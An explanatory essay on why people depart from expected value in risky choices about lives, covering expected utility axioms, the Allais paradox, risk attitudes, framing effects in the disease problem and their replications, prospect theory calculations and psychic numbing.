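# Risky choices about human lives: why people depart from expected value, and whether advisers should correct them

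## The choice between a sure rescue and a gamble on saving everyone

A rescue team, a doctor or a health ministry sometimes has to choose between a plan that will certainly save some of the people in danger and one that might save everyone or no one. Many people prefer the gamble, some even when it saves fewer lives on average. Psychologists have looked for the causes of this preference, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Anyone who advises on such a choice, human or AI, has to decide how to respond to the preference. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides the basic tools for thinking about these choices.

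Suppose a mine is flooding with 100 miners trapped inside, and the rescuers have time for only one of two plans. The sure rescue saves 40 miners, and the other 60 die. The all-or-nothing gamble saves all 100 with probability *p*, and otherwise everyone dies. The rescuers know *p* but know nothing that distinguishes one miner from another.

### Expected value in lives

The expected value of a plan, in lives, is the sum over its possible outcomes of the number of people saved times the probability of that outcome. The sure rescue has only one outcome, so its expected value is 40. The gamble's expected value is *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or 100*p*. The two plans have equal expected value when 100*p* = 40, so the break-even chance is 40%. In general, the break-even chance equals the share of the group that the sure rescue saves.

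Now suppose the gamble has only a 25% chance of working. Its expected value is 25 lives, 15 fewer than the sure rescue. Calculating the gains and losses from switching to the gamble gives the same difference. There is a 25% chance of saving 60 more people, an average gain of 15, and a 75% chance of losing the 40 who would have lived, an average loss of 30.

The figure of 25 is an average over many such choices, and no single rescue would save exactly 25 people. If 100 mines flooded, each with its own independent 25% chance, always choosing the sure rescue would save 4,000 people and always gambling would save about 2,500. The chance that gambling would save at least as many as the sure rescues is below one in a thousand. Somebody who faces one flood in a lifetime can't rely on long-run averages so directly, which is part of why decision theorists looked for a foundation other than long-run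 averages.

Counting expected lives can also favour the gamble. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people in expectation, so expected value favours it, although it will probably save nobody. The expected number is still ten if the probability is 10⁻²⁶ and the prize is 10²⁷ lives, but by then many people find the recommendation very hard to accept. So people can distrust expected value when it recommends a gamble, as it does here, as well as when it opposes one they want to take, as in the mine.

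### At the break-even chance and below it

It matters a lot whether *p* sits at the break-even chance or under it, and discussions of this topic often run the two cases together. At 40%, both plans save 40 people on average. A rescuer who cares only about expected lives has no reason to prefer either, so neither choice can be a mistake by that standard. At 25%, the gamble costs 15 lives on average. (Above break-even the cost falls on caution: at 60%, the sure rescue gives up 20.)

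Many of the famous experiments use the break-even chance. The best known is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Researchers still build scenarios this way. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), which compares AI models with human decision makers, uses scenarios in which the safe option saves 200 of the 600 units at risk. When a scenario gives an exact chance, the gamble also saves 200 on average. Other scenarios give only a range of 10% to 50%, so the gamble saves an average of 60 to 300 units, depending on the chance the reader assumes.

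At break-even odds, the sure option and the gamble save the same number of lives on average. Experiments with these odds can still show that people are inconsistent. If people choose the sure option under one description and the gamble under another, and the outcomes are the same, the wording has influenced their choices. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, describe such reversals as violations of invariance, the requirement that a choice should not depend on how the options are described. That's a real criticism of the choosers, but it doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong, or that anyone would accept extra expected deaths for a chance of saving everyone. Evidence of that willingness has to come from choices where the gamble's odds are worse than break-even.

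### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected value counts the hundredth survivor for exactly as much as the first. Expected utility is more general. It is the same sum, but taken over how good each outcome is:

EU = *p*₁ × *u*(outcome 1) + *p*₂ × *u*(outcome 2) + …

Here the utility function *u* gives each outcome a number that need not be proportional to how many people survive. In the mine, we can set the utility of saving nobody at 0 and of saving everyone at 1. The gamble's expected utility is then *p*, and the sure rescue's is *u*(40), the utility of saving 40 people. The rescuer should gamble if *p* is larger than *u*(40).

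Why should anyone choose this way? One answer is the long run, as with the hundred mines. The other, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, needs no long run at all. They proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, or axioms, then some utility function exists for which that person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The converse holds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four, which in plain words are roughly these:

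- **Completeness.** Of any two options, you prefer one or you are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then you like C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** No outcome is so bad that you would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. This sounds wrong to people who say they would never risk death for $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
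- **Independence.** If two options share a possible outcome, with the same probability, that shared part should make no difference to which you prefer.

The argument depends mainly on Independence, which is also its most disputed premise, though an example makes it seem hard to deny. Suppose there is an even chance that the mine has already collapsed, in which case neither plan saves anyone. Since a collapse is equally bad for both plans, a rescuer who would choose the sure rescue in an intact mine should still choose it when a collapse is possible, even though it is no longer sure.

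But people do break the rule, at least with money. In the example that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953, given here with the encyclopedia's figures, you draw one of 100 tickets. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket you draw, or $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. If the prize on those 66 tickets is then changed to nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people now choose the larger prize. The only change is to an outcome that both options shared, so no utility function can produce both choices.

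Researchers have studied how common this is using the common ratio effect, a close relative of Allais's example in which someone prefers a sure payment to a risky larger one, then switches after the experimenter scales down both probabilities by the same factor. A 2023 survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues found results consistent with the effect in 78% of 143 studies. McGranaghan and colleagues objected in 2024 that random noise in people's answers could produce the same pattern, and found no systematic effect when they asked for valuations instead of choices. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) applied a stricter test to the surveyed studies, counting a violation only when the option chosen more than half the time flips from one pair of options to the other. By that test, 41% of the studies show the effect and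 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 data, the figures are 10% and 10%. People do violate independence, but the difference suggests that how often they do so depends a lot on the sums and probabilities an experimenter picks.

None of this evidence settles whether independence is a good rule. And even someone who obeys all four axioms perfectly may still take the 25% gamble in the mine, because the axioms place no limit on how utility rises with the number of survivors. Expected utility agrees with expected value in lives only if each further life saved adds the same amount. Three simple curves show how much turns on this:

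| How utility rises with the number saved | Utility of saving 40 | Gamble preferred when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Each further life adds less (square root of the share saved) | 0.63 | 63% |
| Each further life adds the same (the share saved) | 0.40 | 40% |
| Each further life adds more (square of the share saved) | 0.16 | 16% |

A rescuer with the last of these curves takes the 25% gamble and breaks no axiom. We can also infer a rescuer's utilities from their choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed. If a rescuer is indifferent between saving 40 people for certain and a 25% chance of saving all 100, then saving 40 must be worth a quarter as much to them as saving all 100. The last 60 lives then account for three quarters of the total value, so each counts for twice as much as each of the first 40. That's a strange way to value miners nobody can tell apart, though perhaps less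 strange if the rescuer's real concern is that nobody gets left behind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about expected utility theory, which seems to require both that your preferences be consistent and that you prefer the means to your ends. There are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not all of them serve your ends. A rescuer who wants as many people as possible to live, but takes the 25% gamble, may have consistent preferences and still be choosing badly by their own standards. To find out, you have to know what the rescuer is trying to achieve.

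### Attitudes to risk

Economists describe these differences as attitudes to risk. Offered a sure option and a gamble with the same expected value, a risk-averse person prefers the sure option, a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. In the mine, the two options have the same expected value when the gamble has a 40% chance of success, so choices at that point show these attitudes most clearly. Choosing the gamble at 25% shows a fairly strong risk-seeking attitude. Choosing the sure rescue at 25% shows much less, because risk-averse, risk-neutral and mildly risk-seeking people would all do so.

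For someone who maximises expected utility, an attitude to risk is just the shape of the utility curve. In the classic case, Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on expected utility repeats his example, in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 but a pauper can't. This pattern is much less obvious for lives, since the fiftieth person rescued would lose as much by dying as the first. Yeo says in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* that it is especially plausible to assume each life saved adds the same value when many lives are at stake.

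Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that anyone who prefers to balance risks equitably among individuals must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths, and that this conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. But not everyone prefers to gamble with lives. When Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), most leaned towards avoiding catastrophe, preferring the certain loss of one unidentified life to a set of small independent risks with the same expected number of deaths.

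A person can also be risk-seeking while counting every life equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two people who would both take one cup of coffee over a coin flip between none and two. One can't enjoy a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory separates these reasons by adding a function *r*(*p*), the weight a person gives to a benefit that arrives only with probability *p*. In the mine, with lives counted equally, the gamble is worth 100 × *r*(*p*). Someone for whom *r*(*p*) = √*p* treats a 25% chance as though it were 50%, values the gamble at 50 lives, and turns down the sure 40. A drawback of Buchak's theory is that independence no longer holds in full.

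We also can't infer a person's attitude to risking lives from their attitude to risking money. In *Pure Risk*, Dillenberger and Lu (2026) model people whose tolerance for risk depends on the kind of thing at stake, even when they would value the outcomes equally if certain. In one of their examples, a traveller is risk-neutral about cash but enjoys not knowing which city a holiday will be in, a combination that standard expected utility theory can't represent.

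These attitudes are hard to measure with a question that has only two answers, because a risk-neutral person is forced to pick a side. Yeo therefore offered a third answer. Participants imagined a captain who could save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. They said whether the captain was morally required to choose the sure rescue, required to choose the gamble, or permitted to choose either. Another group saw the same problem with a sure rescue of 5 and a 10% chance of saving all 50. Opinion was split, with risk aversion the least popular view, and the answers didn't detectably depend on the probability. The exact balance is uncertain because about half of the recruits across this case and a companion case about harm failed an attention check, leaving only 98 usable answers for the rescue. Still, many participants thought the captain could choose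 either option, both of which save the same number of people on average.

### What an adviser could do

Suppose the person in charge of the mine wants to take the gamble at 25% and consults an adviser. The adviser could calculate, working out the two expected values on request and adding nothing. The adviser could inform, volunteering that the gamble saves 15 fewer people on average and leaves everyone dead three times out of four. The adviser could argue that those 15 lives are a reason to change plans, or could correct the choice, treating it as an error and steering the decision towards the sure rescue. Or the adviser could defer, and help carry out the gamble as well as possible. An adviser can combine some of these, for example by giving the figures, arguing once for the sure rescue, and then helping with whichever plan the person in charge chooses.

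## How wording in lives saved or lives lost moves the choice

Even an adviser who only supplies figures has to choose how to word them. In the mine, the sure rescue saves 40 people and lets 60 die, and an adviser could truthfully give either number. Experiments since 1981 have found that people's choices depend on which one they read.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. The questionnaires described the programmes' outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as lives lost.

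| Wording | Sure rescue | All-or-nothing gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving no one: 28% chose it |
| Loss wording (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the sure option was the same for both groups, and so was the gamble. All four options save 200 people on average, so a student who went only by expected value would have been indifferent, but the questionnaire had no box for that.

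Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people see outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional life saved or lost affects them less. On this view, the wording matters because it sets the starting point. Each student saw only one version, so none gave inconsistent answers. But the two groups differ so much that at least half of the students would probably have chosen differently if given the other version.

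### How well the result has held up

Many well-known findings in psychology have not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *priming effects are fake but framing effects are real*, contrasts the collapse of research on priming (the idea that barely noticeable cues steer behaviour) with the good replication record of research on framing. The framing effect in the disease problem has replicated very well, although it is usually smaller than in 1981.

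*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects the main estimates, most of them in Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger's own 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 100 framing studies of many kinds, with about 30,000 participants, and found a *d* of 0.31. A 2018 update corrected for the habit of publishing only positive results and found 0.52. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments and reported every result, found 0.60. During the pandemic, a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries included the disease problem and found 0.61 on a similar measure, Cohen's *h*. The 1981 answers to that problem give an *h* of about 1.05.

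In 1981, the share of people choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points higher under gain wording than under loss wording. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 points. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied the probabilities, the numbers at stake, the layout and whether the stakes were people, animals, crops or money, and the gap averaged about 26 points.

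A real epidemic didn't make the effect go away. In late March 2020, Stephen Doerfler and colleagues gave 281 American adults a version about COVID-19. As Dolan reported in *People with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to gamble ...* (2021), about 66% chose the sure option under gain wording and 35% under loss wording. The source of the participants matters more. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared several online survey services and found the effect on all of them, but its strength ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 means that wording makes no difference and 1 that it decides every answer. (The 1981 result comes to about 0.50.)

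DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the test with a final sample of 1,697 American adults who roughly matched the census on most characteristics. Each participant faced four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard descriptions, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices under gain wording and 47.5% under loss wording, so slightly more than half of the choices under loss wording still went to the sure option. Loss wording reliably moves people towards the gamble, but whether a majority then choose it varies from study to study.

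### Group size and skill with numbers

The psychologist X. T. Wang and colleagues kept the proportions of the disease problem but varied the size of the group between 6, 60, 600 and 6,000 people. Their participants, mostly university students, gambled more often when the group was small, under both wordings. With six people at risk, more than 60% usually took the gamble. The increase was larger under gain wording, so the framing effect often disappeared for groups of 6 and 60. Wang suggests that a small group makes people think of family and close companions, and that wording has the most influence when the people at risk are an anonymous crowd.

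Udagawa (2011), in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size ...*, tested this on the Japanese public, using face-to-face interviews with a random national sample and then a web survey of 1,893 people that described groups of 6 to 60,000. As the groups got smaller, people again gambled more, but the framing effect didn't fade. In both surveys the odds of choosing the gamble were nearly twice as high under loss wording, and in the web survey the effect was clear even for six people. Udagawa's participants were also less willing to gamble than Wang's at every group size. The framing effect may therefore disappear in small groups only among students, while the increase in gambling seems reliable.

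Group size and wording raise different questions about consistency. Replacing "200 saved" with "400 die" changes only the description, while going from 600 people to six changes the situation, and a person might have a reason to want to save a family-sized group whole.

*Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) found no statistically significant difference in the framing effect between more and less numerate students. If the effect came from trouble with arithmetic, the more numerate students should have been much less prone to it. The 108 students, at the University of Iowa, took a numeracy test and rated their preferences in five problems modelled on the disease problem, from 1 (much prefer the sure option) to 7 (much prefer the gamble). The less numerate half averaged 3.40 under gain wording and 4.35 under loss wording. The more numerate half averaged 3.61 and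 4.26, so the effect looks a little smaller in that group.

The two halves did seem to reach their answers differently. The students also rated each option separately, and these ratings almost fully accounted for the choices of the more numerate. Among the less numerate, the wording had a large additional influence that their ratings didn't explain. The sample was small and fairly numerate, so it provides little evidence about people who struggle with percentages. Still, being able to work out that 600 minus 400 is 200 doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the effect.

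### Whether "200 saved" means exactly 200

People who choose differently under the two wordings are usually considered irrational because they violate invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice, which *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* calls one of the least controversial in rational choice theory. But the two descriptions may not mean the same thing to the people who read them.

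The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that the two wordings often don't mean the same thing to readers. In ordinary speech, a number can mean "at least that many". A neighbour who says "I have four" when you need four chairs may own six. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" out of 600 as "at least 200" thinks the sure rescue saves 200 or more, which makes it better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. If they read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", they think the same rescue saves 200 or fewer, so the gamble is better. On those readings, switching from the sure rescue to the gamble is reasonable. The gamble's description is less open to an "at least" reading because it states what happens to everyone whether the gamble succeeds or fails.

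Mandel tested the idea by removing the ambiguity. With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure option when told it would save 200 people, and 26% when told 400 would die. Adding the word "exactly" changed the figures to 59% and 43%, halving the gap. In versions that stated what happened to all 600 people, the framing effect disappeared. Mandel also asked participants, after they had chosen, how they had understood the number. Most picked "at least", and the framing effect appeared among them but not among those who picked "exactly". This result fits the theory, though some participants may have settled on a reading that justified the choice they had just made.

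Later evidence casts doubt on the "exactly" result. In *Exactly* (2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson point out that Mandel had only about 38 people per version and that the shrinkage wasn't statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in place. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the word in a classroom version for years. Among 250 students over two of those years, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply to it.

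Valerie Reyna, a psychologist with her own theory of framing, tested the ambiguity explanation in another way. She, Chick and other colleagues taught participants to fill in the missing half of each description, so that they understood "200 will be saved" to mean that the other 400 would not be. The framing effect persisted. DeKay, reviewing this research, concludes that lopsided ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but doesn't seem to be necessary.

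DeKay's data give the best estimate of how much of the wording effect remains once the ambiguity is removed. Some participants read complete descriptions that used only one verb, either "save" or "die". Under gain wording, the sure option saved 200 people and did not save 400, and under loss wording, 200 people did not die and 400 did (with the numbers scaled to each problem). These participants took the gamble in 25.0% of choices under gain wording and 34.9% under loss wording. Earlier studies mostly found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison, while DeKay had 477.

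Completing the descriptions cut the gap from 24 points to 10, so Mandel was right about much of the effect. But the remaining 10 points are hard to explain by what the numbers mean. Yeo set framing effects aside on the grounds that full descriptions remove them, which now looks too optimistic. Yeo's captain problem holds up better than that argument because it stated both how many would survive and how many would die. In 2001, the political scientist James Druckman used a similar mixed description, telling participants that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and participants divided about evenly between the two options.

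### Comparing "some" with "none"

Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, describes fuzzy-trace theory, which she developed with Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at once: a verbatim form with the exact numbers, and a gist, which is a simple summary of what the information means. Adults tend to decide using the simplest gist, and turn to finer detail only when that gist doesn't tell the options apart.

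In the disease problem, the simplest distinction is between some people and no people. Under gain wording, the sure option becomes "some people are saved" and the gamble becomes "some people are saved or no one is". Both include "some saved", so the choice comes down to some saved or none saved, and people prefer the sure option. Under loss wording, the sure option becomes "some people die" and the gamble becomes "some people die or no one does". The choice is then between some people dying and perhaps no one dying, so people prefer the gamble. The exact numbers still have an influence. Reyna notes that raising the number of lives the gamble could save from 600 to 630 weakens the preference for the sure option but doesn't replace the gist.

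Prospect theory and Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory predict different results when an experimenter deletes part of the gamble's description. One part gives the chance of a zero outcome ("a two-thirds chance that no one will be saved" under gain wording, "a one-third chance that nobody will die" under loss wording). In prospect theory, a zero outcome adds nothing to an option's value, so deleting this part should leave choices the same. In fuzzy-trace theory, mentioning the zero outcome produces the framing effect, so the effect should vanish without it. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that the effect should grow if the experimenter deletes the other part and leaves only the zero outcome.

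Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people from the United States and Europe. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated it with 1,119 people in China. Both studies used four environmental problems, including polluted drinking water and a fish disease. The table gives the share of people who chose the gamble.

| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner, gain wording | Kühberger and Tanner, loss wording | Zhou and colleagues, gain wording | Zhou and colleagues, loss wording |
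|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| "None" part deleted | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the "none" part left | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

The middle row is evidence against at least the simple form of prospect theory, and it matches Reyna's prediction. Zhou and colleagues then varied the gamble's chance of success in a problem about sick children. With the usual descriptions, loss wording raised the share of people choosing the gamble from 46% to 77% when the chance was 25%, and from 57% to 76% when it was 72%. They found the same overall pattern when the gamble saved fewer children on average than the sure option. In that version, 32 children were ill, the sure option saved 10, and the gamble had a 25% chance of saving all 32, for an average of 8.

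This doesn't quite prove that people think in terms of "some" and "none", because deleting part of a description also changes how ambiguous it is. Someone told only of "a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved" has to guess what happens the other two-thirds of the time, and may guess that a few people survive anyway. Fuzzy-trace theory also works only if readers put 200 saved and 600 saved in the same category, "some", although 600 is everyone.

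DeKay compared these explanations by testing 18 versions of the problem, which described each option by its good part, its bad part or both, in every combination. Participants gambled in 11% of choices when they read that the sure option would save some people and the gamble might save no one, and in 82% when they read that some people would die under the sure option and the gamble might lead to no deaths. DeKay also reversed the effect by mentioning the bad side of the sure option under gain wording and its good side under loss wording. People then gambled more under gain wording (62%) than under loss wording (21%).

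A very simple rule predicts most of this. It scores each description +1 for mentioning only the good part, −1 for only the bad part and 0 for both, then subtracts the sure option's score from the gamble's. The higher the result, the more people gamble. The rule did about as well as fuzzy-trace theory, and Mandel's "at least" reading leads to the same scores, so the deletion experiments can't show which explanation is right. Neither the rule nor any version of fuzzy-trace theory DeKay tested explains the 10-point gap between complete descriptions. One modified rule does, by treating "400 people will not be saved" as milder than "no one will be saved", but DeKay did not preregister it.

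### Whether the effect shows a mistake

Reyna accepts that framing effects break the usual rules of consistency, but doesn't think they come from poor thinking. When young children choose between toy prizes, with spinners showing the odds, they roughly follow expected value and show little framing effect. The effect appears as they grow up and rely more on gist. Reyna argues that relying on gist protects adults in other situations, because someone who thinks "no risk is better than some risk" won't take a dangerous bet just because its average outcome is favourable. That may well be true in general, but it doesn't show that gist gives a good answer to the disease problem, where it leads people to opposite choices depending on the wording.

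A different defence, which Sher and McKenzie make and Kühberger reviews, is that a speaker's choice of words carries information. People tend to call a glass half full if they expected it to be emptier. Similarly, an official who announces that a plan will save 200 people may be hinting that this is more than anyone expected, or that the official favours the plan. A listener who picks up the hint is being perceptive. Kühberger concludes from arguments like this that framing research shows how well people communicate rather than how irrational they are.

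*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which violate a rational norm in an experiment, from mistakes, which are choices that turn out badly in ordinary life. Showing that people make an error doesn't establish that they are making a mistake. But this defence depends on the listener having something to learn from the wording. The person in charge of the mine already knows that exactly 40 people will live and exactly 60 will die if the rescuers choose the sure plan, so hearing one number instead of the other gives that person no new information about the miners. If it changes the decision anyway, the charge of inconsistency seems fair. DeKay's results with complete descriptions suggest that this happens to some people, though to far fewer than the 1981 figures imply.

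### Inferring a preference from the answers

If loss wording never pushes anyone away from the gamble, the 1981 results imply that 22% of people would choose the sure rescue under either wording, because that share chose it under loss wording. Likewise, 28% would always gamble, because that share gambled under gain wording. The other 50% would choose the sure rescue under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. The same calculation for the 1999 meta-analysis gives 41% who always choose the sure option, 37% who always gamble and 22% who switch. On these pooled figures, most people would choose the same option under either wording, and they divide fairly evenly between the two.

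In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck show that, with plausible assumptions, researchers can recover the preferences of people who choose consistently however the options are worded. To infer everyone else's preferences, researchers also need to know how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to wording. People whose choices change with the wording might lean the same way as the consistent choosers, lean the opposite way, or have no settled preference.

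Many of the switchers may be indifferent between the options, so the wording can decide their choice. At the break-even chance, both options save the same number of lives on average. The disease problem can't distinguish these people from those who have a strong preference under each wording and would accept more deaths on average to follow it.

A less famous question in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper comes closer to doing so. Most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble kills 80 people on average, five more. But the question mentioned only lives lost. If 100 people were at risk, the same choice could be described as saving 25 of them for certain or taking a 20% chance of saving them all. Tversky and Kahneman report no answers to that version.

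## Why each further death weighs less

Most people would rather run an 80% chance of losing 100 lives than accept a sure loss of 75, and prospect theory gives two reasons. People feel each further death less than the one before, so 100 deaths seem less than a third worse than 75. They also treat a large chance of disaster as smaller than it is. The theory has a formula for each effect, so we can calculate how many lives a person might give up because of them.

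### The formulas and where their numbers come from

The usual numbers come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Their first formula gives the value *v* of an outcome according to its distance *x* from the starting point:

- For a gain: *v* = *x*^0.88
- For a loss: *v* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a loss makes it feel only about 1.84 times as bad. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain.

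The second formula replaces the probability *q* of a loss with a weight:

*w*(*q*) = *q*^0.69 / (*q*^0.69 + (1 − *q*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For gains, the formula uses 0.61 instead of 0.69. People who follow it give too much weight to small chances of a loss and too little to large ones. A 5% chance counts as about 11%, a two-thirds chance as 56% and a 90% chance as 77%. The value of a gamble between a loss and no loss is the weight on the chance of the loss times the value of the loss.

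Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. In three one-hour sessions at a computer, the students chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices, so the gambles were hypothetical. For example, the median student found a 75% chance of losing $100 about as bad as losing $63 for certain.

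When the probability was 50% or more, all 25 students mostly chose to gamble when facing losses and mostly avoided gambling when facing gains. The exact numbers are less certain than this pattern. They are medians of separate estimates for each student, and Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the pattern. None of the gambles involved lives, and Yeo points out that researchers have studied moral judgements about risky rescues much less than the equivalent choices about money. So the calculations below show what people would do if they treated deaths the way these students treated dollars.

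### How bad the odds can get

In the loss wording of the disease problem, the choice is between 400 certain deaths and a gamble that kills all 600 people with probability *q*. The formulas favour the gamble when

*w*(*q*) × 600^0.88 < 400^0.88

The 2.25 would appear on both sides and cancel, so loss aversion plays no part in this choice. Dividing both sides by 600^0.88 gives *w*(*q*) < (400/600)^0.88, or about 0.700.

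If people take probabilities at face value and only the value curve affects their choice, they gamble whenever the chance of losing everyone is below 70.0%, that is, when the chance of saving everyone is above 30.0%. When the weighting formula is added, an 83.3% chance of losing everyone counts as only 0.700, so they gamble whenever the chance of saving everyone is above 16.7%. The table also shows the result of using the weights without the curve, and the same calculations for the flooded mine, where the sure rescue means 60 deaths out of 100.

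| What affects the choice | Disease: gamble if the chance of saving everyone is above | Disease: average number saved at that chance | Mine: gamble if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 33.3% | 200 | 40% |
| Value curve | 30.0% | 180 | 36% |
| Probability weights | 20% | about 120 | 28% |
| Both | 16.7% | 100 | 24% |

Someone who followed both formulas would still gamble at odds where the gamble saves half as many people on average as the sure rescue. But most of that willingness comes from the weights. Diminishing sensitivity to deaths lowers the threshold by only about three percentage points, and misjudging the chance of disaster lowers it by another 13. The choice between 75 certain deaths and an 80% chance of 100 is similar. With an exponent of 0.88, the value curve alone would favour the 75 certain deaths by a small margin, so it can't explain why most people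 chose the gamble. Either the weights were at work or people's sensitivity to deaths falls off faster than their sensitivity to dollars. (An exponent below about 0.78 would be enough.)

The mine's 25% gamble comes out just above the threshold, which is too close to rely on because the formulas are smooth curves drawn through uneven data. The median student judged a 75% chance of 100 deaths to be as bad as 63 certain deaths, so by that raw answer, 60 certain deaths would be slightly better than the gamble.

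When the outcomes are worded as gains, the same formulas predict caution. A person who follows them would take the disease gamble only if it had a better than 42% chance of saving everyone, and the mine gamble only if the chance were better than 55%. If the chance in the disease problem is between 17% and 42%, that person would choose the gamble when told how many will die and the sure rescue when told how many will live. The break-even chance of 33.3% falls within that range, so the formulas reproduce the original framing effect.

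The formulas do less well with the captain's choice, where the sure option saves most of 50 stranded people in one version and a few in another. Under either wording, they predict a preference for the sure rescue when the gamble has a 90% chance of success, and for the gamble when it has a 10% chance. Yeo found no such difference. The sample was small, and judging what the captain ought to do isn't quite the same as choosing. Still, an effect as large as the weights imply would probably have shown up at least weakly, so there is reason to doubt that people distort probabilities in rescues as much as they do with money.

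### Psychic numbing

The exponent for deaths may also differ from the one for dollars. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier study in which people judged the scale of wars from their death tolls. Their judgements followed a curve with an exponent of 0.32, which is far flatter than the money curve, with its exponent of 0.88. With an exponent of 0.32, the value curve alone would make people gamble in the disease problem whenever the chance of saving everyone was above 12%. But when the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which brings the threshold back to 33%. Sensitivity to deaths seems to depend so much on presentation that no single exponent could describe it.

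In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2023, first published in 2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic compares this with how people perceive light. In some experiments, a lamp has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright. Slovic thinks feelings about deaths work similarly, because they evolved to protect small groups from immediate dangers. He calls the loss of feeling psychic numbing, a term Robert Jay Lifton coined for how rescue workers in Hiroshima stopped feeling so they could keep working.

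Slovic draws two curves for how people should value lives and two for how they actually do. If every life has equal value, saving *N* people is worth *N* times as much as saving one, and the curve is a straight line. The curve could instead bend upwards, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community. Of the two curves for how people actually respond, one rises steeply for the first life and then flattens, as in prospect theory, while the other peaks at a single life and then falls.

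Neither curve that Slovic offers as a standard supports taking the 25% gamble in the mine. The straight line is the same as expected value in lives, so it favours the sure rescue. The upward-bending curve might apply if the miners were most of the men in a small village. Losing all 100 would then be more than 100/60 times as bad as losing 60, which would be a reason to want better odds than 40% before gambling. The curves that describe how people actually respond can favour the gamble. A flattening curve does so if its exponent is below about 0.56, because the last 40 deaths then count for much less than the first 60. The curve that falls after its peak also favours the gamble.

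### How the size of the group changes the value of a rescue

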